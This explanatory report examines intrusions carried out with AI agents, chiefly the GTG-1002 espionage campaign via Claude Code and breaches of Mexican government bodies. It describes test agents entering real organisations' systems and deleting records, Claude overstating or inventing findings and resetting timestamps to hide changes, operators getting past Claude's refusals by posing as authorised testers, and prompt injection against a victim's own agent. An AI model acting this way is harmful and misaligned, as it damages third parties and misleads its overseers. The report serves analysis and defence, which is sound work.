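# Intrusions carried out with autonomous AI agents: the reported cases and what they show about attackers' tools

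## What it means for an AI agent to run an intrusion

An intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer system or network, usually to steal data, extort money or do damage. Since 2025, security firms and AI companies have described intrusions in which attackers handed part of the work to an AI agent. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. In these intrusions, the actions were commands run against other people's computers.

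The best documented cases are an espionage campaign run through Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in September 2025; two campaigns against governments and financial firms in Latin America; the JADEPUFFER database extortion; a lone operator's use of the Chinese model DeepSeek against exposed servers in May 2026; the intrusions into Thailand's Ministry of Finance in mid-2026 and Taiwan's government systems in July 2026; and two campaigns against many organisations at once, one against FortiGate firewalls and one known as GT13. Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from firms that sell security products or AI models. Those firms, and the journalists who follow them, use "autonomous" to describe quite different ways of dividing the work between agent and person.

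### The stages of an intrusion

A hypothetical accounting firm with forty staff has a web portal where clients upload documents, a file server with tax records, a login server that holds everyone's accounts and permissions, and staff laptops. Only the portal can be reached from the internet.

Intruders begin by searching for targets. They may be looking for any portal with a known vulnerability, with no interest in this firm in particular. A known vulnerability is a software flaw listed in a public catalogue, usually under a CVE number, and the software's maker has usually issued a fix. This firm has not installed the fix, and the search finds several hundred portals in the same condition.

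The next step is initial access, the first entry into the victim's systems. The intruders take a public exploit, which is published code that demonstrates how to use the flaw, and adapt it until it works on the portal. A stolen password or a deceptive email would also have worked. They are now inside one machine, with only the portal software's permissions, and can see little beyond the upload folder.

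So they look for greater rights on that machine, a stage called privilege escalation. Suppose a carelessly configured maintenance program there runs with an administrator's rights. The intruders take it over and gain those rights. They can then read data that ordinary users can't, including the password the portal uses to store papers on the file server.

They use that password to reach the file server, where they find a technician's account that gets them into the login server. Moving from one compromised system to others in the same or a connected network is called lateral movement. Along the way, they set up a channel for sending instructions to the compromised machines ("command and control") and another way to get in if the firm repairs the portal. Finally, they copy the tax records out of the network ("exfiltration") or do damage, for example by scrambling the files and demanding money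 for the key.

Real intrusions are less orderly. Intruders go back a stage when something fails, and they spend most of their time looking around, reading error messages and trying again. An agent can take over much of that tedious work.

Counts of attacks also depend on which stages they include, so an agent reported to have "attacked" a thousand organisations may only have scanned them. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, in its *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (March 2026)*, counted 73,093 items of threat intelligence from government agencies in a month. Of the items whose type it could identify, 49% concerned gathering information, mainly by scanning, probing and deceiving staff; 24% were attempts to get in, and 11% were actual intrusions. Agencies reported 55 incidents that month.

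### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in and produces text. An attacker who consults a chatbot about the accounting firm has to run each suggested command and paste the result back into the chat. The attacker is the only link between the model and the machine, and so sees every step and sets the pace.

An agent framework replaces that link with software. It gives the model a terminal (a place to run typed commands), a memory, other tools and a channel for instructions. The operator, the person or group who sets up and directs the agent, states an aim. The model requests an action, such as listing the files on the portal machine. The framework runs the command and adds the output to the model's input. If the output shows that the command was refused, the model tries another approach. This cycle continues until the model reports that it has finished or somebody stops it. Anthropic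 describes this pattern in its own security tests, where the model alternated between reasoning and acting without a person taking a turn. The runs it examined involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Automation is old. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, reached thousands of computers within a day without anyone steering it. But its author had decided in advance what it would do. Likewise, a script that attacks the accounting firm's portal sends what its author wrote. If the portal responds unexpectedly, the script stops or follows a branch that the author planned.

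An agent can work around an obstacle without being given the steps. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a run in which an agent did this when it needed an account with a public software registry. The account required an email address, the email address required a phone number, and the phone number cost money. The agent tried several ways to get the money and failed, then backtracked and found a free email provider it could use.

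The same run shows the weakness of the method. The agent's own conclusions go back into the text it works from, so a mistake can affect everything it does afterward. Early on, this agent considered whether it was on the real internet, wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, and never revisited the question.

A model can read only so much text at once, so during a long run the framework condenses the older text and keeps notes in files. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs warned users that this condensing can cause "amnesia", in which the agent loses the safety rules its user had set. The notes are useful to investigators because they are stored on the operator's server with the logs.

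### Hermes, OpenClaw and unattended mode

Two of the relevant frameworks are free, open-source products for ordinary users. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first, OpenClaw, under another name in November 2025, and it became hugely popular early in 2026. The non-profit foundation that now runs OpenClaw advertises it for sorting an inbox, keeping a calendar and checking in for flights, which users can ask it to do through WhatsApp or Telegram. For these tasks, it reads and writes files and runs commands, either with full access to the computer or inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer.

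Hermes followed in February 2026, one of a wave of similar agents, according to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Nous Research, a laboratory that also trains models, makes Hermes. The laboratory's *Hermes Agent* describes a general-purpose agent that can run on a five-dollar rented server and take instructions over Telegram. The agent remembers earlier sessions, saves procedures that worked as reusable "skills", and starts sub-agents that work in parallel on separate parts of a job. Users can connect it to models from many suppliers.

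An intruder could use either product with few changes, though neither is a hacking tool. The memory that stores a user's preferences can also store a list of the accounting firm's machines and passwords. The agent can save a skill at one portal and reuse it at the next, and one sub-agent can search the file server while another tries to get into the laptops.

An ordinary user would worry about the agent doing something foolish on the user's own machine, and the frameworks have approval systems to prevent that. By default, according to Nous Research's *Security*, Hermes compares each command with a list of risky patterns. A second model reviews any command that matches, allowing harmless ones, refusing dangerous ones and referring doubtful ones to the user. If the user does not answer within five minutes, the command does not run.

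In unattended mode the agent runs commands without asking a person to approve them. Hermes calls this "YOLO mode". It removes the questions for the session and leaves only a short fixed list of forbidden catastrophes, such as wiping the whole disk. (Hermes also has a setting literally named "unattended mode". That one governs sessions which other software starts, and by default it refuses risky commands.)

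Even with the questions switched on, Hermes does not ask a person about every command. It asks about those that match certain patterns, mostly for deleting files, overwriting settings and stopping services. Any other command runs at once, whatever its effect on someone else's network. Hermes also skips the check when it runs inside a container, a closed-off area, because damage there cannot reach the host computer. So the fact that an attacker ran Hermes without YOLO mode is poor evidence that somebody approved each step.

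OpenClaw has the opposite default. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, commands on the host computer run without approval unless the user tightens the policy, and this was already the documented default in May 2026. YOLO mode in an attacker's Hermes therefore shows an investigator that someone chose it, while the same state in OpenClaw may only mean that nobody changed the settings.

In unattended mode, an agent acts without waiting for its operator's approval. It can search the accounting firm's file server all night while the operator sleeps, and a dozen sub-agents can run at once, far too many for one person to keep approving. The mode also removes a chance to catch mistakes, so Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs advises users to require manual confirmation before an agent touches credentials, sends email or runs system commands. Use of the mode does not prove that the operator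 was absent, because an operator can still read along and send a new order at any time.

### How much the agent decides

Intrusions with agents differ in how much a person still decides. A rough scale, with the accounting firm as the example, has five levels.

| Level | The agent's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Explains the flaw in the portal | Runs every command |
| Single steps on request | Lists the machines that the portal can reach | Reads the result and gives the next order |
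| Whole stages | Works on the portal machine until it has administrator's rights or gives up | Decides whether and where to go next |
| Several stages in a row | Gets from the portal to the tax records without new orders | Names the firm and the aim |
| Choice of targets and aims | Finds the firm and settles what to steal or break there | Starts the agent |

"Autonomous" in a headline may mean any of the last three. The Record, a news outlet, called the agent in the Thai ministry's network "autonomous", although the researchers had not determined how the attackers first got in. People may have opened the network before the agent started work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a victim's statement about a different break-in, used the word for a much larger claim, that an agent drove the intrusion "end to end".

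The level can also change during a single case. The share of commands that the agent issued is a poor guide to the level, because an intrusion involves many commands but few decisions. A person who types only the name of a firm and an order to copy its tax records, and leaves the agent to work all weekend, has still made the two choices that matter most to the victim.

### Break-ins without an attacker, and a victim's own tool

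Some of the most discussed break-ins of 2026 were carried out by AI agents during tests, with no attacker involved. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an agent had reached some internal datasets and several service credentials; it found no tampering with public models. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent was its own, a combination of models in an internal test of hacking ability, and later added that the models had used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives a fuller account. Anthropic then disclosed that its test agents had entered the systems of three organisations, and in one of them had taken credentials and reached several hundred rows of production data. It later found a fourth case, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions another, which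 the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing. The security firm Sophos sensibly called the Hugging Face break-in more "a containment story than an attacker story". These incidents are evidence of what agents can do to real systems, but they are not evidence of what attackers do with agents.

Hijacking an AI tool that the victim already runs is also different from using an agent to run an intrusion. Suppose the accounting firm had its own AI agent to handle incoming messages. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs warns that attackers can hide instructions in web pages or messages that such an agent will read, and so cause it to open a back door or delete files. Intruders who got in that way would be exploiting a weakness in the firm's own systems, and would not need their own agent to run the intrusion.

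### How the cases come to light

Outsiders learn of these intrusions from victims' statements, decoy systems, exposed workspaces, or AI companies' logs.

A victim can see what happened inside its own network but not beyond it. Hugging Face used a log of more than 17,000 events to list the stages in order and what the intruder had touched, though it needed its own AI agents to separate real damage from diversions within hours. On 16 July it did not know which model had driven the agent and assumed the agent belonged to an attacker. Without OpenAI's disclosure five days later, the case would probably still count as an attack. Victims also have reason to make the adversary sound formidable. Many may never notice an intrusion, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not noticed its agents.

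A honeypot is a decoy machine that researchers set up to be attacked and watched. It records each command in order and to the second, so researchers can see how an intruder reacts to an error and have good evidence of its speed. They must infer whether an agent or a person sent the commands, for instance from the pace or from explanatory comments in the code, and they cannot see the operator's instructions. Success against a machine whose owners want it attacked is also weak evidence of how an intruder would fare against a network with defenders.

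The most informative evidence comes from exposed workspaces, which are attackers' servers or archives that anyone can read. The security firm Hunt.io and the journalist Bob Diachenko found such a server during the intrusion described in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026). The Record reports that its hundreds of files included malware, stolen credentials, attack scripts and AI agent logs. Files like these can show both the operator's orders and the agent's actions, which evidence from a victim or a decoy cannot. But they cover only what passed through the server, and in this case they did not show how the attacker first got in. When an agent writes in its notes that it has captured a machine, that is only the agent's conclusion, so a researcher has to look for the stolen file or working password that would confirm it.

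AI companies can read what their customers asked and what their models did in response, across many targets at once. They cannot directly see what an operator did outside their service, and they get no logs from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Outsiders mostly have to trust the company's interpretation of its records.

That reading can change even when the investigator has complete transcripts and good reason to look closely, as Anthropic did with its own test agents. Its first search covered 141,006 runs but missed an incident from January 2026 because the company had overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. In its later account, Anthropic added that one agent had deleted records, which it had not mentioned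 in its July post. It also withdrew its first explanation, that the agents had attacked real systems because they believed them to be simulated, and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed. Outsiders can check far less about the espionage campaign of September 2025, which Anthropic detected on its own service, than about these tests.

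## The espionage campaign run through Claude Code in September 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, who broke into organisations with the help of Claude Code, stole data and threatened to publish it. The criminal may have hit at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

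Claude Code took part in nearly every stage. It scanned thousands of remote-access gateways for weak points, collected passwords during live break-ins, and reworked malicious programs after security software detected them. It then read the victims' financial records to judge how much each could pay, and drafted the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, though another passage of the same report puts some above $500,000. Anthropic printed simulated session summaries and ransom notes rather than the originals.

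In August, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code made "both tactical and strategic decisions" for the extortionist. In November, it wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop" in that case, and that they stepped in much less often in the larger espionage campaign. Anthropic made less of the agent's autonomy in the extortion case once it had a stronger example, but the two cases did differ. The extortionist worked alongside the agent during the break-ins, starting from remote-access gateways that were already compromised. The espionage operators entered a target into software that ran Claude for hours, then came back to approve what it had found.

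### The group and its targets

Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it traced the accounts involved, banned them as it found them, and notified the authorities and some of the affected organisations. On 13 November it published a 13-page report titled *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and a shorter announcement with the same title.

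Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored it. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, gave some of the reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with earlier Chinese state groups, and its targets fitted the aims of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein held back other evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the attribution is. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

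The group targeted roughly 30 financial institutions, chemical manufacturers, government agencies and large technology companies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. According to The Verge, the company told The Wall Street Journal that the hackers had taken sensitive data from four victims and had not succeeded against the US government. CyberScoop's story opened by saying Anthropic had claimed that the group breached at least 30 organisations, which confuses the targets with the victims. Anthropic has not named any of them, and its report does not explain how it confirmed the successful intrusions.

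### From a target to stolen data

People first had to build the agent framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the system. It connected Claude Code to other programs through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving a model access to outside tools. This let Claude run commands on dedicated attack machines, operate a web browser, analyse code, test systems for flaws and receive a signal when an exploit had worked. The tools were mostly free and familiar network scanners, password crackers, and programs for attacking databases or examining software.

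The framework divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to Claude sub-agents. One might scan for flaws, another might test whether a password worked, and a third might extract data. The operators got Claude to comply by passing the work off as legitimate security testing and hiding its full purpose.

Anthropic's report is unclear about how much of the coordination Claude did. Anthropic first describes Claude as the orchestrator that broke the attack into jobs. A paragraph later, it calls Claude an "execution engine" and says the surrounding software tracked progress, managed the transitions between stages and combined the results. If ordinary code written by the operators handled those transitions, some of the apparent autonomy was a plan that people had made in advance, as it was with the Morris worm.

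People chose the targets. An operator entered one and pressed a button, and Claude began examining the organisation's systems. It worked on several targets at once and kept a separate record for each. Without guidance, it mapped the internal network of one organisation the group had breached, identified databases and other valuable systems there, and catalogued hundreds of services elsewhere. According to Klein, Claude then sent a list of its findings to a person and waited for that person to review it before testing for ways in.

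In the report's example of the next stage, Claude found a flaw that let an outsider make a victim's server send requests on the outsider's behalf. It researched the flaw, wrote an exploit, confirmed from the responses that the exploit worked, and wrote up the result. A person read this and approved the attack, but only after Claude had already tested the exploit on the target. Claude then used the exploit to get in and began listing the internal services and administrators' pages. The agent's work took one to four hours and the person's took two to ten minutes.

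Once inside, Claude collected passwords and certificates, tested them on other systems and worked out which systems each one opened. Anthropic describes the human role in this inconsistently. In its overview, people authorised the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement. In its detailed account, they reviewed the credentials and authorised access only to "particularly sensitive systems", which would have left the agent free to move through much of a network without human approval.

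Claude had the most freedom when collecting data. In the report's second example, it logged in to a database with stolen credentials, worked out its structure and copied account details, including scrambled passwords. It identified the accounts with the greatest rights and created a new account. It then downloaded the results, sorted them by intelligence value and wrote a summary. This took two to six hours. A person spent five to twenty minutes reading the summary and approving the final choice of data to take. The example shows no approval for the new account, even though it left a lasting way into the victim's system.

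Claude also kept notes on the services, credentials and data it had found and the methods it had used. With these notes, a campaign could resume days later, or a different operator could take it over. Anthropic believes that the group handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, but does not describe the evidence.

Most of this belongs at the whole-stage level of the autonomy scale set out earlier, because the agent completed a stage and a person then decided whether to go on. Anthropic estimates that each campaign had "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points". It also says in its report that the framework "autonomously progressed" from reconnaissance to the removal of data, which fits poorly with that estimate. Klein described the operation more modestly, saying "it's not fully automatic or fully agentic".

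The operators' office hours point the same way, because they suggest that the agent did little while nobody was there to direct it.

### Where 80 to 90 percent comes from

The campaign's most repeated number is the share of the work that Claude did. Anthropic has put it at 80 to 90 percent each time, but has described the work differently. Logan Graham, head of the company's Frontier Red Team, which studies the dangers of advanced models, gave the latest version under oath on 17 December 2025. His testimony is in the official hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

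| Where the figure appears | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| Report, November 2025 | "All tactical work" |
| Announcement, November 2025 | "The campaign" |
| Testimony to Congress, December 2025 | Work "that previously required humans" |

These are three different quantities, so one pair of numbers could describe them all only by coincidence. Tactical work leaves out choosing the targets and, on any normal reading, building the framework, while the campaign as a whole would include both. Work that previously required humans should leave out the scanning that ordinary programs have done by themselves for decades.

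Anthropic bases its estimate of how the work was split between Claude and people on "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns". It does not publish a count of tasks or a rule for deciding which ones a person did. It also puts the people's share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort", without defining effort.

The estimate of 10 to 20 percent for people's share does not seem to be based on time. In the first of the two worked examples, a person spent two to ten minutes and the agent spent one to four hours. In the second, a person spent five to twenty minutes and the agent spent two to six hours. People account for about 3 to 5 percent of the time when the low ends of the ranges are compared with each other and the high ends with each other. That is well below the estimate, which must therefore include something the examples leave out or use a different unit.

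The figure is best read as Anthropic's informed judgement that Claude did most of the hands-on work. Anthropic is well placed to judge this because it could see the requests. But nobody else can recalculate the figure, and it does not directly measure how much more an operator could get done with Claude.

The request rate has a firmer basis, but Anthropic had to correct it. The company originally announced that Claude made thousands of requests per second, then changed this on 14 November to thousands of requests in total at the peak, "often multiple per second". At three requests per second, 3,000 requests take about 17 minutes rather than one second.

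The corrected rate is still too high for a person to have typed each request, but several sub-agents running at once could easily reach it under a person's close supervision. Anthropic also treats the fact that Claude took in far more data than it wrote as confirmation that the model was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for a person, but an agent reading long scan results would also take in far more than it wrote.

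### The model's errors

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The errors also matter for the figures above, because an agent saves less work than its output suggests if a person has to try every password it claims to have captured. Anthropic does not give an error rate, show any of the failures or say how long the checking took, and the few minutes of review in its examples may not include it. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave the company credit for disclosing the campaign but wrote that defenders still did not know where the model had hallucinated, how often people had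 to intervene or how reliable the results were.

### The dispute over the report

Many security researchers criticised Anthropic's report, mainly because it gave them nothing to check. It included no indicators of compromise, the traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Reports of this kind usually include them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected the complaints. A researcher known as djnn objected that the report did not identify the tools or the information taken, and that little of it was verifiable. The Stack pointed to a better example from the month before, when the security firm Volexity published indicators along with its case that another group, believed to have links to China, was using language models.

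Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. That partly answers the complaint of Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, that the report held nothing defenders could act on, though a small organisation outside those agreements did not have the indicators. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, Dan Tentler, a founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked to see logs that would verify the campaign. Sharing indicators privately does not meet that request or allow public verification.

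Tentler's better-known remark, quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, was weaker. He asked why models give these attackers what they want 90 percent of the time, when everyone else gets flattery, stonewalling and nonsense. But the 90 percent figure was the share of the work Claude did, not the rate at which it obeyed or succeeded. A model that fails often can still do most of the work if it keeps trying.

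*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that some independent researchers doubted Anthropic's account because they thought agents could not yet carry out tasks of many steps without human input. That view became harder to defend in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face without an attacker directing them. The incident makes Anthropic's account easier to believe, but it involved later models and does not establish what Claude did in September 2025.

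The academics quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* had a narrower objection. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, accepted that the model had scanned networks, written exploits and collected credentials. She doubted that it had done 90 percent of the work, because people had supervised the critical decisions and corrected errors, and called the operation "a hybrid model". Klein's answers largely support her. People built the framework, chose the targets and reviewed the results between steps. CyberScoop counted at least four points in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checked Claude's output or sent it back for more work.

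Politicians' descriptions also varied. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "AI-assisted, partially autonomous", which fits the evidence better than Anthropic's phrase "without substantial human intervention". At the hearing three weeks later, subcommittee chairman Josh Brecheen spoke of attacks with "little to no human interaction".

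Critics also complained that the tools were ordinary. Beaumont said that the attackers had invented nothing new and that defenders could already detect their techniques. Anthropic does not dispute the first point. It states in its report that the group relied on open-source tools, and argues that the danger lies in combining them. Tim Mitchell of Sophos told TechRadar that defenders faced no new kind of attack but had less time to notice and stop this one. Mitrokotsa thought that existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiency. Testing that would require running the same tools with and without the model and comparing the results, and Anthropic has published no such comparison.

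The harshest comments were about Anthropic's own interest in the story. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which had released open-weight models, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that regulation would wipe out open-source competitors. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The Stack reported that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief at the time had backed away from a claim about a model's skill at finding software flaws, after a researcher noticed that the model had apparently made up both the flaw and the fix.

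Anthropic has a commercial interest in the story, since it ends its report by urging security teams to use AI for defence and presents Claude as a means of doing so. But it also admitted that spies had used its product for real break-ins and that its safeguards had not stopped them at the start. An invented story would probably have made the safeguards look better. The commercial interest is a good reason to distrust the report's adjectives and ask for logs, but it is weak evidence that the campaign never happened.

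It is unclear why Chinese spies would use an American company's model when that company could watch them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that in their place she would have built something in-house, and that she suspected the group wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. Graham's testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security counts against this, because he said the group had put significant resources into getting around Anthropic's safeguards and detection. The simpler explanation is that Claude was useful and the operators expected to go unnoticed for long enough.

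### What 2026 added

Anthropic has since published more about GTG-1002, mostly comparing the group with other attackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to compare 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, compared with 16 for the median account, but several accounts that Anthropic rated as low-risk used more than 30.

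The number of techniques therefore did not set the group apart. Guru and colleagues say it differed in how it used an agent to link the stages of an attack, as Anthropic had argued in November. Their data suggest that this was unusual. Only 54 of the 832 accounts had used Claude for lateral movement, and most attackers wanted help with preparation, such as writing malicious programs. Guru and colleagues also give GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the score rises with the model's contribution to the harm, which Anthropic assessed itself.

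The same paper says the group also compromised critical infrastructure organisations in several countries, but it does not name them.

The public catalogue MITRE ATT&CK has an entry for the campaign, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, which gives the group a "likely China nexus". The entry takes its list of techniques from Anthropic's report, so it repeats the company's evidence in a standard format and does not independently confirm it.

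Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) calls the campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which is weaker than the "high confidence" of the year before. The company does not explain the change, which may only be loose wording. Anthropic also says that the group's way of working, in which people set the targets and review what the agents take, has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

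One of the new cases makes the story of GTG-1002 more plausible. Anthropic describes a group linked to Russian espionage that used Claude to automate much of its work, including running commands on victims' systems. Microsoft had reported in July on the group's method for stealing data and delivering malicious software through hotel networks, so another company had seen part of the operation. A state's spies had apparently again chosen an American model that its maker could monitor. Anthropic also included indicators of compromise for the Russian case, which other defenders can search for in their own networks.

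## Two campaigns against governments and financial firms in Latin America

*Vibe Hacking*, published by the security company Trend Micro in May 2026, covers two campaigns: a breach of Mexican government systems, which Trend Micro calls SHADOW-AETHER-040, and a campaign against financial firms in Brazil, which it calls SHADOW-AETHER-064. The evidence is far better for the Mexican campaign, which began about six weeks after Anthropic's report on GTG-1002. The attacker left conversations with AI on a badly secured server, so outsiders could read them, whereas they never saw what the GTG-1002 operators typed to Claude.

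### How the Mexican conversations came to light

In late 2025 Trend Micro began to see attacks on Latin American governments and on financial, aviation and retail companies. It then found the server the attacker used to control compromised machines, where the files were open to outsiders. They included conversations in which the attacker gave orders to an agent running on Claude. According to these conversations, the attacker compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. Trend Micro does not name them, and says the attacker got the data in only some cases.

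SHADOW-AETHER-040 is almost certainly the breach that Gambit Security, an Israeli company, had already described. Gambit published a first account on 24 February 2026 and a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Trend Micro compared its evidence with an early news report and a later, fuller report that included indicators of compromise, and confirmed that both were about the group it was tracking. The dates also fit. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) describes a separate examination of an attacker's server, which held conversations with Claude in Spanish and logs of intrusions starting on 27 December.

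Gambit found the material while testing new ways to monitor hackers online. It had a reason to emphasize the find's importance, since Claims Journal (2026) reported that it released the research alongside news that it had raised $61 million. But other firms have also read the attacker's files. They may have read largely the same files, so their agreement is good evidence that the conversations exist but weaker evidence of what happened on the victims' machines.

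### Who did what

Gambit's technical report, as summarised in SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), counts 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands executed by the AI over 34 sessions. That is about one prompt for every five commands, and 32 prompts per session. There could still have been long unsupervised stretches, but these averages do not suggest an attacker who named a target and came back the next day. Gambit also found that Claude Code generated about 75 percent of the commands run remotely. Unlike Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 percent for GTG-1002, this is a share of something that can be counted, though it does not show who made the decisions.

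Trend Micro similarly concluded from the conversations that the operator used the agent "primarily as an assistant", watched what it did and interrupted when it went the wrong way. The opening of the same report presents the agents as having a much larger role in the two campaigns, carrying out attacks from the first entry to the theft of data.

Each order that Trend Micro lists covered one job. For example, the operator told the agent to open a hidden connection into a victim's network, or to install a back door and make sure it kept working. Other jobs were to search logs and settings files for passwords, map the internal network, try to gain higher privileges on a server, try collected passwords on the machine that managed everyone's accounts, and copy databases out. Most of these jobs fall between single steps and whole stages on the autonomy scale.

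Claude worked out how to do each job. During the break-in at the federal tax authority, it edited one attack script eight times in seven minutes. In another case, according to SOCRadar, it found a scheduled task that it could alter, listed several ways to use it, and helped the operator gain full control of the server. It also reset the altered file's timestamps to make the change harder to notice. The operator had Claude keep notes on each victim in a separate folder so that it could resume unfinished work.

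The operator also asked Claude to explain unfamiliar systems and to suggest where else to find the identities of government employees. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, thought these questions showed that some of the break-ins were opportunistic. If so, Claude had some influence over the choice of victims, though a person gave the orders.

A program sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 data from 305 of the tax authority's internal servers, and the model returned 2,597 reports on what each machine did and how it might be useful. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes how the operator then used these reports to give Claude new tasks. GPT-4.1 was not working as an agent, because it only analyzed the data the program sent, but it may still have saved a great deal of tedious reading.

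### What Claude did unasked

Claude showed the most initiative at the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, in northern Mexico. Gambit asked Dragos, which specialises in securing industrial systems, to study this intrusion. Dragos examined more than 350 files, mostly AI-written attack scripts, and reported the results in *AI in the Breach*.

In January 2026 the operator, already inside the utility's office network, told Claude to explore it. Nothing suggests that the operator was interested in the equipment that runs the water supply. Claude found a server that passes data between such equipment and the office network, recognised what it was and rated it as an important target. After seeing that the login page required only a password, Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that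 the attacker reached the industrial systems.

Claude not only worked out how to do a job here but also picked out a new target within the network. Dragos leaves open whether the operator approved the password attempts before they began. It also warns against exaggerating the case, since Claude used no new technique against industrial equipment. Claude contributed the knowledge that this server mattered, which the operator apparently lacked.

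In a second example, Claude gained full control of a civil registry server, then copied the file of scrambled passwords and tidied up timestamps without being prompted, according to Check Point Research. Check Point Research also notes that these steps were consistent with the operator's standing instructions on penetration testing, which Claude read at the start of every session, so Claude was probably applying those instructions to a new machine.

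### Refusals and dead ends

Claude refused some of the work. Trend Micro found that it often did so when the operator identified the target as a government body. It also objected when the operator wanted to delete logs and hide the history of commands. "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions," it replied, according to a transcript that Gambit gave to reporters. (A bug bounty is a reward that an organisation offers outsiders for finding flaws in its systems.)

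The operator eventually got Claude to comply by presenting the break-ins as authorised security testing and changing the instructions until it stopped objecting. At the tax authority, the operator could run commands on a live server about 40 minutes after Claude's first refusal. Claude refused some requests later on, but this did not stop the campaign.

Well-maintained networks did more to hold the attacker back. In some of the networks that Trend Micro studied, the agent could not find a way beyond the first machine, and the operator failed. SOCRadar puts the Monterrey utility in this group and credits its up-to-date software and careful handling of passwords. That may be too generous, since Dragos calls the compromise of the utility's office network "significant" and, according to Gambit, the attacker took about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 records of suppliers' bids.

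For the Monterrey intrusion, Claude wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules and gave it a name ending in "APEX PREDATOR", but Dragos found that the modules were built on publicly available techniques. Trend Micro argues that agents that write new scripts for each task are harder to detect than people using well-known hacking tools. This is plausible, but both campaigns also used several well-known hacking tools, according to Trend Micro's own lists.

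### What the attacker took

Gambit's figures changed between its first account and its technical report, and Trend Micro's cover a shorter period.

| | Gambit, February 2026 | Gambit, April 2026 | Trend Micro, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | About a month from December | Late December to mid-February | 27 December to 4 January |
| Mexican government bodies | Ten, plus a financial institution | Nine | Six |
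| Data | 150 gigabytes | Counts of records for most bodies | No total |
| Models | Claude, with help from OpenAI's models | Claude Code and GPT-4.1 | Claude |

The early count of ten comes from *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026). The counts of six bodies in the first nine days and nine by mid-February are compatible. Trend Micro names only Claude because it describes only the agent, and GPT-4.1 worked outside the agent's loop.

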